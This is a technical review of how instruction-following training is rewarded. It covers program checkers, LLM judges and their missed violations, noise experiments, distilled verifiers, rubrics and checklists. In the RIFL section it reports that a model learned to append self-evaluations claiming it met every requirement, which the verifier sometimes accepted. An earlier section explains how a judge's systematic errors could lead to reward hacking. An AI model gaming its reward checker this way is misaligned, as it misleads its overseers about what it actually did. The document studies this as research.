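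### Attempts to move the boundary

AGENTIF uses a language model to slightly extend what code can check. For example, one constraint requires an abstract of at least 100 words. A program can count words but may be unable to locate the abstract, so the model extracts it and code counts its words. The count is exact, but the result can still be wrong if the model extracts the wrong passage.

In *Complex Logical Instruction Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reverse AutoIF's order. Their method, LogicIFGen, starts with a program and derives the instruction from it, which removes the need to search for a function afterwards.

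The programs are solutions to competitive programming problems. A model first replaces meaningful names with neutral ones, so that the tested model can't recognise the problem. It also adds state trackers, variables that record what happens while the program runs. Then it describes the program in ordinary language. The description is checked for omissions and discarded if it still fails after three rounds. The correct results come from running the program on test inputs.

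One instruction the researchers print goes roughly like this. Sort a list of numbers from largest to smallest. Add each number to a running total and put it in a bag. Whenever the total falls below zero, take the smallest number out of the bag and subtract it from the total. At the end, report how many numbers are left, how many you removed and the most the bag ever held.

For the list 4, 1, −2, −6, the running total is 4, 5, 3 and then −3. The model must then remove −6, which brings the total back to 3. The right answer is three numbers left, one removed and a maximum of four in the bag. A model that guesses only the first figure fails, because LogicIFGen also checks the state trackers.

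The resulting benchmark has 426 instructions and 3,050 test cases. Five experts, all co-authors, judged that 97% of the instructions fully and correctly described their programs. In 2025, GPT-5 followed 85.0% of the instructions correctly and Claude 4 Sonnet followed 69.7%, both using reasoning before answering. Most of the 21 models tested scored below 60%.

LogicIFGen makes long procedures checkable, including loops, branches and intermediate steps that a word count can't represent. It extends the kinds of instructions a program can check, but only towards more complex logic. The researchers motivate the work with an instruction to keep asking a user for clarification until the model fully understands what the user wants. A program can easily express this loop, but it can't check whether the model has understood the user, which is the condition for ending the loop.

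A different approach uses a model for the parts of an instruction that need one and code for the rest. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a checker that works this way. A language model translates an instruction into a logical formula whose parts are the separate constraints. For constraints that code can check, a model writes a Python program. For the others, it writes a short prompt for a model judge. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then combines the verdicts.

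Suppose someone asks for a warm condolence note that is under 80 words unless it tells a story about the mother. With L for the length limit, S for telling a story and W for warmth, the formula is

(L ∨ S) ∧ W

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A warm note of 120 words passes if it tells a story. A checker that treated the word limit as an unconditional requirement would reject it. NSVIF can also report which part failed, and Su and colleagues found that this feedback helped models follow instructions better without further training. They report that NSVIF clearly outperforms language models used directly as judges on VIFBench, their own benchmark of 820 labelled examples.

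NSVIF also avoids AutoIF's selection effect. If a Python program still fails after several repairs, NSVIF passes the constraint to a model judge instead of discarding the instruction. This keeps a wider range of instructions, but the verdicts are less dependable. For the condolence note, code decides only L. If the judge misclassifies "She loved her roses" as a story, Z3 will accept an overlong note, even though the code counted the words correctly and the logic was valid.

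The translation can go wrong too. If the model writes "and" where the user meant "or", every later step checks the wrong instruction. Su and colleagues acknowledge that NSVIF is subject to the usual language model hallucinations, and that people can disagree about semantic constraints.

NSVIF still largely can't check requests that state no constraint, because its formula depends on what the user asked for. Su and colleagues say it isn't meant to judge the quality of the writing in itself. For example, a note to a grieving neighbour could meet the length limit and pass the judge's check for warmth, but still tell her that her mother's death was for the best.

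## Model judges in place of the program

A program can't check whether a condolence note is warm, so developers usually use a model judge for that. The judge's prompt contains the user's instruction, the constraints to check and one answer from the model in training. It also specifies a fixed form for the verdict, such as "yes" or "no" for each constraint. A script converts the verdict into a number, which GRPO uses just as it would a reward from a program.

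Suppose the note must be warm, avoid religious consolation and suit a neighbour the writer hardly knows. The judge can give a single verdict on whether the note meets all three constraints. Peng and colleagues chose this method to save compute. The judge can also give three verdicts in one reply, or assess each constraint under a separate prompt. The developer can then average the separate verdicts to give partial credit, or multiply them so that the note earns credit only if it meets every constraint.

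Separate prompts take more compute, but judges miss many more violations when they assess several constraints at once.

### Violations that judges miss

In January 2026, Zeng, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Precision over Diversity*. Three experts labeled 200 instances, half from IFEval for hard constraints and half from CFBench for soft ones. They agreed closely on the hard constraints (a kappa of 0.91) and fairly well on the soft ones (0.78). The researchers then compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of four language models and a rule checker, which is a set of verification functions.

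The table gives percentages. "Caught" is the share of violations that the checker detected.

| Checker | Hard: precision | Hard: caught | Soft: precision | Soft: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 96.0 | 81.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, constraints together | 86.0 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, constraints singly | 85.8 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B, together | 80.7 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 33.1 |
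| QwQ-32B, singly | 83.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, together | 76.5 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, singly | 82.6 | 59.3 | 83.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, together | 71.5 | 9.2 | 71.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, singly | 74.5 | 29.6 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

Zeng and colleagues don't define precision. They describe the rule checker's 96.0 as a rate of agreement with human judgments, but precision normally means the share of accepted answers that comply. On either definition, the precision of a judge that accepted every answer would equal the share of all answers that comply. If 70 of 100 answers complied, its precision would be 70, though it would catch no violations. A judge with a precision in the seventies can therefore be almost useless for finding violations.

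The "caught" columns are more informative. Qwen3-32B would miss about 79 of 100 answers that violate a soft constraint if it judged the constraints together, and about 45 if it judged them one at a time. The rule checker would miss about 19 of 100 answers that violate a hard constraint.

Nineteen is high for a task that programs are good at. The experts may have rejected answers that followed a constraint literally but missed its purpose, like the note about "garden-variety grief".

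The sample is small, and only some of the instances contain violations. If 30 of the 100 soft instances do, one answer would move the figure by more than three points, so the difference between QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B as single judges means little. The jump from 20.9% to 54.7% is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample. It's also unclear how purely soft the soft half is, since about a quarter of CFBench's constraints concern numbers or format.

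Zeng and colleagues suggest that judging constraints one at a time helps so much because constraints interfere with each other when a model assesses them together. In their test, adding a second soft constraint lowered the share of violations caught by 5.6 points.

Judging each constraint separately gives the judge more chances to reject a bad answer. If an answer violates two soft constraints and Qwen3-32B misses each violation with a probability of 45%, it misses both only about 20% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. But separate judgments also give the judge more chances to reject a good answer. Under the same assumption, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of met constraints would reject at least one constraint in 23% of fully compliant answers to an instruction with five constraints. If the developer multiplies the verdicts, all of those answers get a reward of 0.

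### Do newer judges do better?

Missed violations are still the main weakness of model judges. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges in March 2026 on 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. The instructions include conversations with several turns and standing instructions from developers. Scripts supplied the correct verdicts for instructions that came with scripts, and people supplied the rest.

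The table uses F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For violations, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of reported violations that are real and R is the share of real violations that the judge reports. The last column shows Kendall's correlation between the judge's ranking of several answers and the correct ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Ranking |
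|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |

The answers met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would have an F1 of about 0.85 on the constraints met. All the judges score high in the first column, but Qwen3-32B does no better than this baseline. The second column separates the judges far more clearly, and Gemini 3 Pro comes fairly close to the human score.

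The human score is only 0.744. People also miss violations or disagree about what counts as one, and the annotators' first verdicts agreed at a kappa of only 0.67.

The ranking column matters most for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Wen and colleagues found that specialised reward models, which score answers without being prompted about each constraint, all stayed below 0.2. They also found that judges did worse on constraints of style and situation than on more objective ones, and worse when the answers were better. The last finding is a problem for training, because answers should improve as training goes on and so become harder to judge.

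*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer judges in May 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human annotators labelled the benchmark's 653 constraints as met, partly met or violated. The paper found that judges with strong overall scores didn't always detect the rarer labels reliably. Because 555 constraints were met and only 65 were violated, a judge could get 85% right by labelling every constraint as met.

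Lee and colleagues also measured how consistent the verdicts were. They asked a judge the same question five times with random sampling, reworded the prompt, and paraphrased or rearranged the answers in ways that shouldn't change any label. More accurate judges weren't always more consistent. Letting a judge reason before its verdict made it more accurate, but not always more consistent.

Some other tests in 2026 reached more favorable conclusions, partly because of their design. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge semantic, business and legal constraints, and reported an agreement of 0.82 with a human annotator on 250 answers, compared with 0.94 between two annotators. The researchers call this a high degree of reliability, and it may be, but an overall agreement figure can hide poor performance on violations, as it would in MCJudgeBench.

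*SEQUOR* (2026) measures judges' accuracy separately on answers that satisfy a constraint and answers that violate it. It paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks, had proprietary models write one answer of each kind for each constraint, and counted how often four open models judged each kind correctly. However, deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than failed attempts to follow a constraint, and reinforcement learning mostly produces failed attempts.

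### What false passes do to the reward

Let a be the share of complying answers that a judge accepts, and f the share of violating answers that it accepts. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a complying answer earns a − f more on average than a violating one. For a perfect judge, this difference is 1. If each checker accepts every complying answer, the difference based on the figures from Zeng and colleagues is 0.81 for the rule checker on hard constraints. On soft constraints, it is 0.55 for Qwen3-32B judging singly and 0.21 for Qwen3-32B judging together.

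This example of the effect on GRPO's advantages again uses 16 answers, of which four comply and 12 violate a constraint, and rounds the number of false passes to a whole number.

| Checker | False passes | Advantage of a complying answer | Average advantage of a violating answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 of 12 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| Rule checker | 2 of 12 | +1.29 | −0.43 | 1.72 |
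| Qwen3-32B, singly | 5 of 12 | +0.88 | −0.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, together | 9 of 12 | +0.48 | −0.16 | 0.64 |

In the last row, 13 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.81)/0.39, or about +0.48. Nine of the accepted answers are violating ones, and training makes them more probable. The average advantage of the violating answers is negative only because the three that the judge rejected get about −2.08 each.

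So the signal is much weaker and noisier, but it still points in the right direction, and the model could learn to comply with enough prompts.

Wrong rejections can also do damage, especially late in training. If all 16 answers comply and the judge wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. A perfect judge would have given them all zero. When the answers are equally good, an unstable judge therefore produces a training signal that consists entirely of its mistakes.

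### The noise experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested how much a weaker reward signal matters by degrading a good one. They trained on hard constraints with a rule checker, but with probability p they set an answer's reward to 1 regardless of the checker's result.

Up to p = 10%, the trained model got no worse and improved slightly on IFEval. Above that, performance generally fell as the noise increased. The researchers' explanation is that a little noise usually leaves the order of the answers in a group intact and may encourage the model to explore answers it would otherwise have abandoned.

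The tolerance is less surprising given how the noise changes the reward. An answer with an expected reward of r now has an expected reward of p + (1 − p)r, so the difference between complying and violating answers is multiplied by 1 − p. At 10% noise, nine tenths of the difference remains. When Qwen3-32B judges soft constraints together, about a fifth of the difference that a perfect judge would give remains, which is far outside the range that proved harmless.

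Zeng and colleagues also used the shares of violations caught to estimate how much noise a model judge adds, and compared training runs at matching noise levels. On IFEval, models trained on hard, soft and mixed constraints scored almost the same, within half a point at p = 50%. They conclude that the accuracy of the reward matters more than the type of constraint. Their account of CFBench is harder to follow, because the model trained on hard constraints did significantly better there than the other two, yet they conclude that training on hard constraints fails to generalize when the reward is noisy.

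A bigger problem with treating a judge's errors as noise of this kind is that a real judge probably makes the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers added errors at random, so a cold note was as likely to pass by mistake as an effusive one. If a real judge mistakes effusive notes for warm ones, every effusive note in the group passes, and the model learns to write effusively. Averaging over more prompts removes random noise, but it makes the model learn a consistent mistake more thoroughly. That would be reward hacking, and a judge with a false-pass rate of 10% could still cause it if the wrongly passed notes shared a feature that the model could learn to produce.

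### Paying for the verdicts

A judge like QwQ-32B is slow because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before each verdict. Peng and colleagues ran it on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, with one verdict covering all the soft constraints in a prompt. Each training step used 32 prompts with 16 answers each, and scoring those 512 answers took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the step's time.

A stronger model from another company doesn't solve this. Zeng and colleagues considered judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro impractical as a source of rewards because providers limit how many requests a customer can make. They made training faster by keeping at most one soft constraint in each prompt and removing prompts on which the model never earned a reward. A training step for a 32-billion-parameter model then took 8.23 minutes, compared with 19.63 minutes for the original mixture of hard and soft constraints.

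Another option is a smaller judge. Peng and colleagues collected about 130,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with answers from six models, and had QwQ-32B write a step-by-step verdict on each pair. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on these verdicts to produce IF-Verifier-7B. It runs on a single H800 and takes about 120 seconds per batch. This is a third less time than the larger judge takes, on an eighth of the hardware, so each batch uses about a twelfth of the GPU time.

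To test it, the researchers trained Tulu 3 SFT, the Tulu 3 model after fine-tuning but before preference training, with different judges. Code checked length and keyword constraints in every run. The table shows the 2025 results. GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) scored the benchmarks that need a judge. The IFEval column gives the strict score per prompt, FollowBench the average share of constraints met, and CFBench the share of instructions with every constraint met.

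| Judge used in training | IFEval | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not trained to judge | 77.1 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

IF-Verifier-7B does about as well as its teacher on FollowBench and slightly worse on CFBench. Oddly, the largest gap is on IFEval, which has only hard constraints. One likely reason is that the judge checks many format constraints in the training data because they are awkward to check in code, so a weaker judge also weakens training on format.

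The untrained 7B model gave higher rewards at the start of training, but they grew little afterwards, as we'd expect if a lenient judge passes most answers from the beginning.

IF-Verifier-7B learns from QwQ-32B's judgments and has no more accurate source to learn from. In the Zeng test, QwQ-32B caught 33.1% of soft violations when judging together and 57.5% when judging singly. The smaller model will probably learn to miss whatever QwQ-32B consistently misses.

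### Labels from the instructions themselves

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) train a judge without using a larger model's verdicts. They start with a simple request and add up to five constraints, one at a time, and a model writes an answer at each stage. The answer written after the kth constraint is added, oₖ, should meet that constraint. The previous answer, oₖ₋₁, probably doesn't, because the model wrote it without seeing the constraint. They use oₖ as a positive example for the judge and oₖ₋₁ as a negative one, without anyone having to read either.

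In one of their examples, the task is to give the characters and main conflict of a story about two girls and a rumour, with an added time limit on the events. The answer written with the time limit spreads the quarrel over a week, from Monday's rumour to the end of the friendship, while the answer written without it doesn't mention time.

The judge is a classifier f(o, c), which estimates the probability that answer o meets constraint c. For each added constraint, training minimizes

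−log f(oₖ, cₖ) − log(1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ))

so the classifier learns to give the first answer a high probability and the second a low one. During GRPO, this probability is the reward for a soft constraint, while rules give 0 or 1 for a hard one, and the total reward is the average. Using probabilities helps to avoid ties. When the researchers replaced them with 0 or 1, the trained model's loose score per prompt on IFEval fell from 71.7 to 69.9.

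The labels can be wrong in either direction, since a model may write a warm note without being told to or fail to write one when told to. To check the labels, Ren and colleagues had three students rank the answers in 50 groups by how well they met the constraints. The students' rankings matched the assumed order very closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94. This shows that answers written with more constraints usually meet more of them, but not that every label is right.

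A later paper, *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), offers a more direct check. A classifier trained on the automatic labels reached 85.3% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for one trained on human labels. On this data, at least, human labeling would have improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

The classifier is also fast because it outputs a probability directly instead of writing out its reasoning. On groups of five answers to instructions with five constraints, it took 0.3 seconds per group, compared with 7.4 for IF-Verifier-7B and 37.1 for QwQ-32B judging each constraint separately. Its rankings agreed with human rankings as well as IF-Verifier-7B's did (0.61 for both), but less well than QwQ-32B's (0.75). Ren and colleagues describe their classifier as matching QwQ-32B's effectiveness. Models trained with the classifier scored nearly as high on IFEval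 as those trained with QwQ-32B (71.7 against 72.5), but the gap was larger on CFBench (42.0 against 46.0).

I expect the classifier to be least reliable on responses that try to meet the constraint and narrowly fail. Its negative examples come from a model that wasn't trying to meet the constraint, and the labelling method marks any failed attempt in its training data as a success. In reinforcement learning, the model always sees the constraint, so most violations are failed attempts. The classifier may not reliably distinguish a note that tries to be warm but ends up gushing from a good one.

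Rules remain better for hard constraints. Removing them and letting the classifier score everything lowered the IFEval score from 71.7 to 67.5 and the score on Collie, a benchmark of precise constraints on words and sentences, from 27.0 to 20.1.

### Does practice on checkable tasks improve a judge of tone?

A developer can also keep training the judge, or critic, while the main model trains. The main model answers maths problems, coding tasks and instructions with hard constraints, and programs score the answers. The critic learns to prefer the answers that passed. It then compares answers to open-ended requests, and its preferences become the reward for those. Because the critic keeps learning from the main model's latest answers, its judgments may stay accurate as those answers change.

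The method depends on accuracy carrying over from checkable items to soft ones. A critic that learns to reject a note of 85 words when the limit is 80 may learn to read constraints carefully and to stop giving answers the benefit of the doubt. Both habits would help it catch soft violations, which judges often miss. But this training would not correct a critic that mistakes effusiveness for warmth, because no program can detect that mistake.

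The reliability figures from Zeng and colleagues are compatible with such a carry-over. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches the most violations, followed by QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The order is the same for hard and soft constraints, whether the models judge constraints together or one at a time. However, these models differ in size, age and training, and a generally better model will tend to be better at both kinds. So we can't infer from this order how improving one model on hard constraints alone would affect its judgment of soft ones.

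The classifier from Ren and colleagues also doesn't show whether training a critic on programs' verdicts helps it catch violations of soft constraints, because the classifier was trained on examples of soft constraints. An improvement in a main model trained with a continually updated critic wouldn't show this either if the critic had also learned from human preferences, as critics usually do. A direct test would start with two copies of one critic, train only the second on programs' verdicts, and compare how many human-labeled soft violations each catches.

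## Rubrics for open-ended requests

The WildIFEval user who wants to make quick money from 100 dollars states no constraint that a program or a judge could check. A rubric supplies constraints as a list of yes-or-no criteria for that request, including some that the user didn't mention but would probably care about. A person or, more often, a language model writes the list before training. During training, a judge or a program decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward.

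The term "rubric" comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They expect a rubric's criteria to be independent of each other and checkable one at a time. A program can then check some of the criteria, and a judge can check the rest.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer as

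r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common mistakes an answer should avoid.

An invented rubric for the 100-dollar request might have four criteria:

- The answer warns that fast, high returns carry a high risk of loss (essential, 1.0).
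- It suggests something that a person can start with 100 dollars (important, 0.7).
- It doesn't recommend gambling (pitfall, 0.9).
- It has fewer than 300 words (optional, 0.3).

A program checks the word count, and a judge checks the other criteria. The weights add up to 2.9, so an answer that fails only on length gets 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. The table shows the rewards for a group of four answers and the advantages GRPO would calculate from them. The last column shows the advantages if the word count were the only criterion.

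| Answer | Criteria failed | Reward | Advantage | Advantage, word count only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible plan with a warning, 350 words | Length | 0.90 | +0.50 | −1.73 |
| Plan to buy lottery tickets, with a warning, 200 words | Gambling | 0.69 | −1.22 | +0.58 |
| Warning about risk and nothing else, 50 words | Suggestion | 0.76 | −0.64 | +0.58 |
| Sensible plan with a warning, 250 words | None | 1.00 | +1.36 | +0.58 |

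When the word count is the only criterion, training makes the lottery plan more probable and the longer, sensible plan less probable. The full rubric reverses both effects. But the lottery plan still gets 69% of the maximum reward, and it would get a positive advantage in a group of worse answers.

If we delete the first three criteria and give the word count a weight of 1, the formula becomes r = c₁, which is the reward in RLVR with a single program check. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe RLVR as a special case of their method. The formula also closely resembles the IFTrain reward, except that a judge can supply some of the verdicts. (Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but it makes no difference to GRPO, because the advantages stay the same when every reward in a group shrinks by the same factor.)

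### Does a rubric beat a plain score?

A developer could skip the rubric and have the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. They used GPT-4o to generate the medical rubrics and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to generate the science ones, giving both models reference answers to work from. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

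The rubrics were tested in two ways. In one, the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the results. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The baselines were a rating without a rubric, a rating against the reference answer, and a fixed list of four generic criteria used for every prompt.

The overall rating with a rubric did best. Compared with the plain rating, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also did slightly but consistently better than the rating based on a reference answer. The generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

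So the formula performed worse than the judge's overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are brittle, though a sum does show which criterion lost an answer points. The overall rating has another drawback for program-verified data, because a program's verdict is no longer guaranteed to affect the reward. The judge may detect that an answer is too long and still give it a 9.

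A second experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was again the judge.

| Training method | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

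A reference answer alone and a rubric alone help about equally, and having both helps more. Small differences here mean little, because what appears to be the same setup as the last row scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons.

Open-ended requests have many good answers, so a rubric based on one reference answer may penalise the others. It can also reproduce mistakes. In one example the researchers give, a science question mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the rubric includes an important criterion on explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

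Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score (37.2% with or without them). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. According to the paper, pitfalls describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, so that meeting one earns credit. But a pitfall in its printed medical rubric reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood chemistry too fast. With a positive weight, that criterion would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

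### Learning from expert rubrics

Researchers at Meta made heavier use of human experts. Their paper, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), presents a training method called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning) and a benchmark to test it. In RIFL, one model writes rubrics, another judges answers and a third learns from the rewards. All three start as copies of Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model.

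The rubric writer was trained on several thousand rubrics written by experts. Its agreement with expert rubrics on new prompts rose from an F1 of 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, it would still miss about a fifth of the experts' criteria, and about a fifth of the criteria it wrote would not be in the experts' rubrics.

To train the judge, which they call a rubric verifier, He and colleagues had experts mark answers criterion by criterion and explain each verdict. They first trained the verifier to imitate these explanations on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. This second stage is a form of RLVR, since a program can compare two yes-or-no labels even when the criterion concerns tone. Agreement with people on held-out examples rose from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.656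 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini (0.723).

In early training runs, the model learned to add claims that its answer met every requirement, and the verifier sometimes accepted them. He et al. therefore added two criteria to every rubric: an answer must be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete. The paper illustrates the difference with number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the two criteria just told the jokes. The one trained without them followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set.

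The AdvancedIF benchmark has 1,645 dialogues. Human experts wrote every prompt and rubric, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. o3-mini judges the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The table shows the percentage of Maverick's answers that passed before and after RIFL, in November 2025.

| Part of AdvancedIF | Dialogues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
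| One request with at least six instructions | 402 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 736 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Standing instructions from a developer | 507 | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| Average of the three | 1,645 | 51.4 | 58.1 |

A gain of 6.7 points is too large to be explained by chance in which dialogues the benchmark contains, and o3-mini was not used for the training rewards. However, the same contractor supplied the training prompts, the expert rubrics and the benchmark. The gain was smaller on MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark of long conversations (from 37.4 to 40.3), and close to zero on IFEval, where Maverick already scored 89.9. The experts also avoided prompts that test factual accuracy, so AdvancedIF wouldn't show whether training had made the answers less accurate.

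RIFL uses the verifier to check even countable constraints. One prompt in the paper is for a party invitation in a dragon's voice with only five exclamation marks. The answer that He and colleagues present as the good one came from the model trained with the fine-tuned verifier. It has ten exclamation marks, an error that a one-line program would have caught.

### Partial credit or none

RIFL gives a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. He et al. also tried using the fraction of criteria met as the reward, and a hybrid that averages the two. They report average AdvancedIF scores of 58.1 for the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 for the fraction and 55.7 for the hybrid, and conclude that stricter rewards encourage a model to satisfy the whole rubric.

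The hybrid's reported average of 55.7 looks wrong, because its scores on the three parts of the benchmark are 55.7, 53.3 and 49.5, which average 52.8. Someone probably copied the first score into the column for the average. If so, the hybrid did worst, and the scores no longer follow the order of strictness. All-or-nothing grading still wins by several points, but it had an advantage because AdvancedIF grades answers the same way.

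Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of the groups of eight answers had any difference in reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from the rest. With a graded reward, 44% of the groups had a difference, and the trained model was up to 6% better at getting the right passages into the top three results.

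The two results are compatible if the models started at different levels. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria and GRPO samples answers in groups of 16. If a model meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 17% of its answers meet all eight, and only about 5% of groups have no fully successful answer. If it meets each criterion 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of its answers meet all eight, and about 76% of groups have no fully successful answer. An all-or-nothing reward would then provide no training signal for most groups. Maverick already met every criterion in about half of the AdvancedIF dialogues, so it rarely had this problem.

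Easy prompts are a problem too. Bansal and colleagues found that every answer failed in 18% of groups under the pass-or-fail reward. If the 6.5% figure is for the same set of groups, every answer passed in about three quarters of them.

### Checklists with programs attached

A checklist is a form of rubric. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small Qwen2.5 models answered each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read these answers, which varied in quality, and listed the ways an answer could fail. After training on these checklists, a model met every constraint in 75.3% of FollowBench instructions, compared with 72.8% after training on checklists taken directly from the instructions.

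The method pairs a judge with generated programs. For each item, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores. If the model is highly confident that code can check the item exactly, it also writes a program that scores the answer 0 or 100. The item's final score is then the average of the program's score and the judge's average score.

Averaging the program's and judge's scores differs from giving hard constraints to code and soft ones to a judge. If an answer is too long and the judge misses this, the program's 0 and the judge's 90 average to 45, which weakens the result of an exact check. But the judge's score can also offset a faulty program's. In one example, when asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, an answer of garbled text in several languages gets 100 from the program and 0 from the judge. Such program errors are likely because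 the researchers left out AutoIF's test cases and filters.

They used the scores to pick the better of two answers, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on any single item, and trained on those with DPO. In early experiments, some models gave an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, the researchers gave every checklist an item that requires a direct response without padding and in a suitable tone.

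The main comparison is with reward models, which learn what to prefer from examples. The table shows 2025 results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after DPO with preferences from different sources. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models, and the last row uses the same 72B judge without a checklist. IFEval scores are strict and per prompt, and FollowBench scores are the share of instructions with every constraint met. InFoBench also tests instructions with several requirements, and Arena-Hard tests general quality on difficult user requests.

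| Source of preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |

Checklists are the only source that didn't lower any score. The results support the paper's title on stated constraints but not on general quality, where the Skywork reward model raised AlpacaEval 2 by 5.3 points and checklists raised it by 0.9. A reward model can favour qualities that nobody thought to put on a checklist, though it may also share some superficial preferences with the AlpacaEval judge.

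Using only programs gave 73.6% on FollowBench and using only the judge gave 73.8%, so combining them helped a little. For the base model, which had no earlier instruction training, dropping the programs raised the FollowBench score from 51.7% to 55.3% and the Arena-Hard score from 19.4% to 23.1%.

The judging took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs with 25 scores per item, compared with about three hours to train a model. Using three scores per item reduced the judging time to 32 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but not on FollowBench.

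### What the criteria leave out

Models write most rubrics, and their criteria differ from people's. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics that models and people wrote for the same tasks. The best automated method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from general criteria that people had chosen. A larger share of the models' criteria were rigid but hardly necessary (13.7%, compared with 8.4% for people). *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar gap in medicine, where models given no examples captured the general intent of the human rubrics but not the detailed clinical criteria. A few examples in the prompt helped only modestly.

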